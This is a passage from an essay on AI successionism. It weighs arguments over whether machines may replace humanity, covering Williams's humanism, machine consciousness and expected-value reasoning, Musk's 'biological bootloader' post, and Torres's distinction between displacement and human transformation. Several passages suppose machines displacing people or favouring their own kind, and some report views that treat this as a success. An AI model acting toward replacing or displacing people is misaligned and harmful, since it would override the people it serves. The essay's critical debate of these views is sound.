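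A racist could ask that question too, after giving up false claims about intelligence. Williams acknowledged that group loyalty often comes with lies and violence, so he needs some way to tell acceptable loyalties from the others. One way is to look at what the loyalty is supposed to justify. A family may refuse to give up its home to a happier family, but it may not burn down that family's house. Similarly, loyalty to humanity can justify refusing to make way for machines, but not cruelty to machines that can suffer. Williams thought that if people met creatures who could argue back, it would no longer be enough to ask how people should treat them.

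If people may favour people because they are people, as Williams argues, then machines may equally favour machines. So although his argument gives people a reason not to consent to being replaced, it doesn't give machines a reason to spare them.

Someone who believes in objective value can still reject the succession view, because intelligence is a poor measure of worth. Few people think a physicist has a stronger claim to a seat in a lifeboat than a cleaner does. Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, objects that calling AI "superhuman" leaves out what is most important about being human. A machine may far outperform people, but people love one another mostly for qualities other than performance.

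### Uncertain minds and unwilling people

Nobody knows whether any machine is conscious or how to find out. If the successors felt nothing, they could fill the galaxy with magnificent buildings and nobody would enjoy them. Bostrom has called such a world "a Disneyland without children".

Uncertainty about whether machines are conscious doesn't by itself defeat the utilitarian argument for replacing people. Suppose again that conscious machines would get 100 times as much value from Earth's resources as people would, and that unconscious ones would get none. If p is the chance that the machines are conscious, the expected value of replacing people is 100p, compared with 1 for keeping them. Replacement therefore has the higher expected value whenever p is more than 1%. But extinction is permanent, so it would make more sense to find out first whether the machines are conscious, especially while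 there is plenty of room for them elsewhere.

Uncertainty about whether an AI can suffer is also a reason to treat it with care. If there is a fair chance that it can, it would be wrong to act as if it certainly couldn't.

Even if we knew that machines were conscious and much happier than people, nobody would be entitled to kill people to make room for them. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Sutton's "children" would also inherit the world from billions of people who, unlike parents, never chose to have them.

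Torres writes that approximately all of the world's 8.3 billion people don't want AI to take over. This is rhetoric, because some people clearly do want it, but they seem to know they are few. At a symposium he organised in New York, Faggella told a guest that it was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with the guest. The developer whom Teslo met in San Francisco talked as if humans' future purpose "had already been settled somewhere else and by someone else".

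Machines replacing people without killing them is a harder case. Suppose everyone freely decided not to have children, and the last people died comfortably in old age with machines looking after them. This would violate nobody's rights. One could still think it a terrible loss, for the same reason it would be sad if the last speakers of every human language died, even peacefully. It is also hard to imagine eight billion people all making that choice without pressure.

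### The argument over Musk's post

On 5 October 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". In August 2014 he had written that he hoped people were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that this looked increasingly probable. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that the new post turned his old warning into a possible success, though he still expressed concern about AI safety.

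The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, responded that the richest man in the world was "ready to replace humans with machines". Torres reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI also took Musk to mean that people were building a successor species. Musk's sentence is less definite. It describes what success would be for a bootloader, but doesn't say whether people should still be around afterwards. Arena Magazine's *the silicon man* suggests that if people really were a bootloader, their last job would be to "sit back and watch the show", which implies that they would survive. But since Musk builds AI and calls this outcome a great success, people can reasonably ask what he expects to happen to them.

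The post came during a wider argument about what to call such views. In Vox, Sigal Samuel described "AI successionists" as people who think AI is humanity's "rightful heir" and should take over even if people go extinct. The statistician Olle Häggström also wrote about AI successionism. Torres (2026) objects in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the term covers only one of two groups who would accept the end of the human species. One group wants independent machines to displace people "like an invasive species let loose on an island". The other wants people to become something else, by enhancing their bodies or moving their minds into computers.

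Torres places Sam Altman in the second group because Altman has argued that people must merge with machines to survive and has signed up to have his brain preserved for possible uploading. The investor Peter Thiel is a similar case. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) recounts an interview in which Thiel hesitated when asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. He eventually said it should, then explained that he wanted technology to transform people completely, in heart and mind as well as body.

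The distinction is useful because the two groups want different things for the people alive today. If everyone chose to change and survived the change, the species could end without anyone dying, whereas if machines displaced everyone, people would lose their lives or at least their future. Both outcomes are extinction in the biological sense, but using the same word for them hides the difference that most people would care about.

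Torres has a better point about those who refuse to change. Some people hold what Torres calls the coexistence view, that enhanced beings and ordinary humans could live side by side. Torres finds this "totally implausible" because ordinary humans would be useless and would use up resources that the enhanced beings wanted. This is step (4) with enhanced people in place of the machine, and the danger would again come from competition for resources rather than from uselessness. The enhanced people might also care a good deal about the others, since many would have unenhanced parents or old friends.
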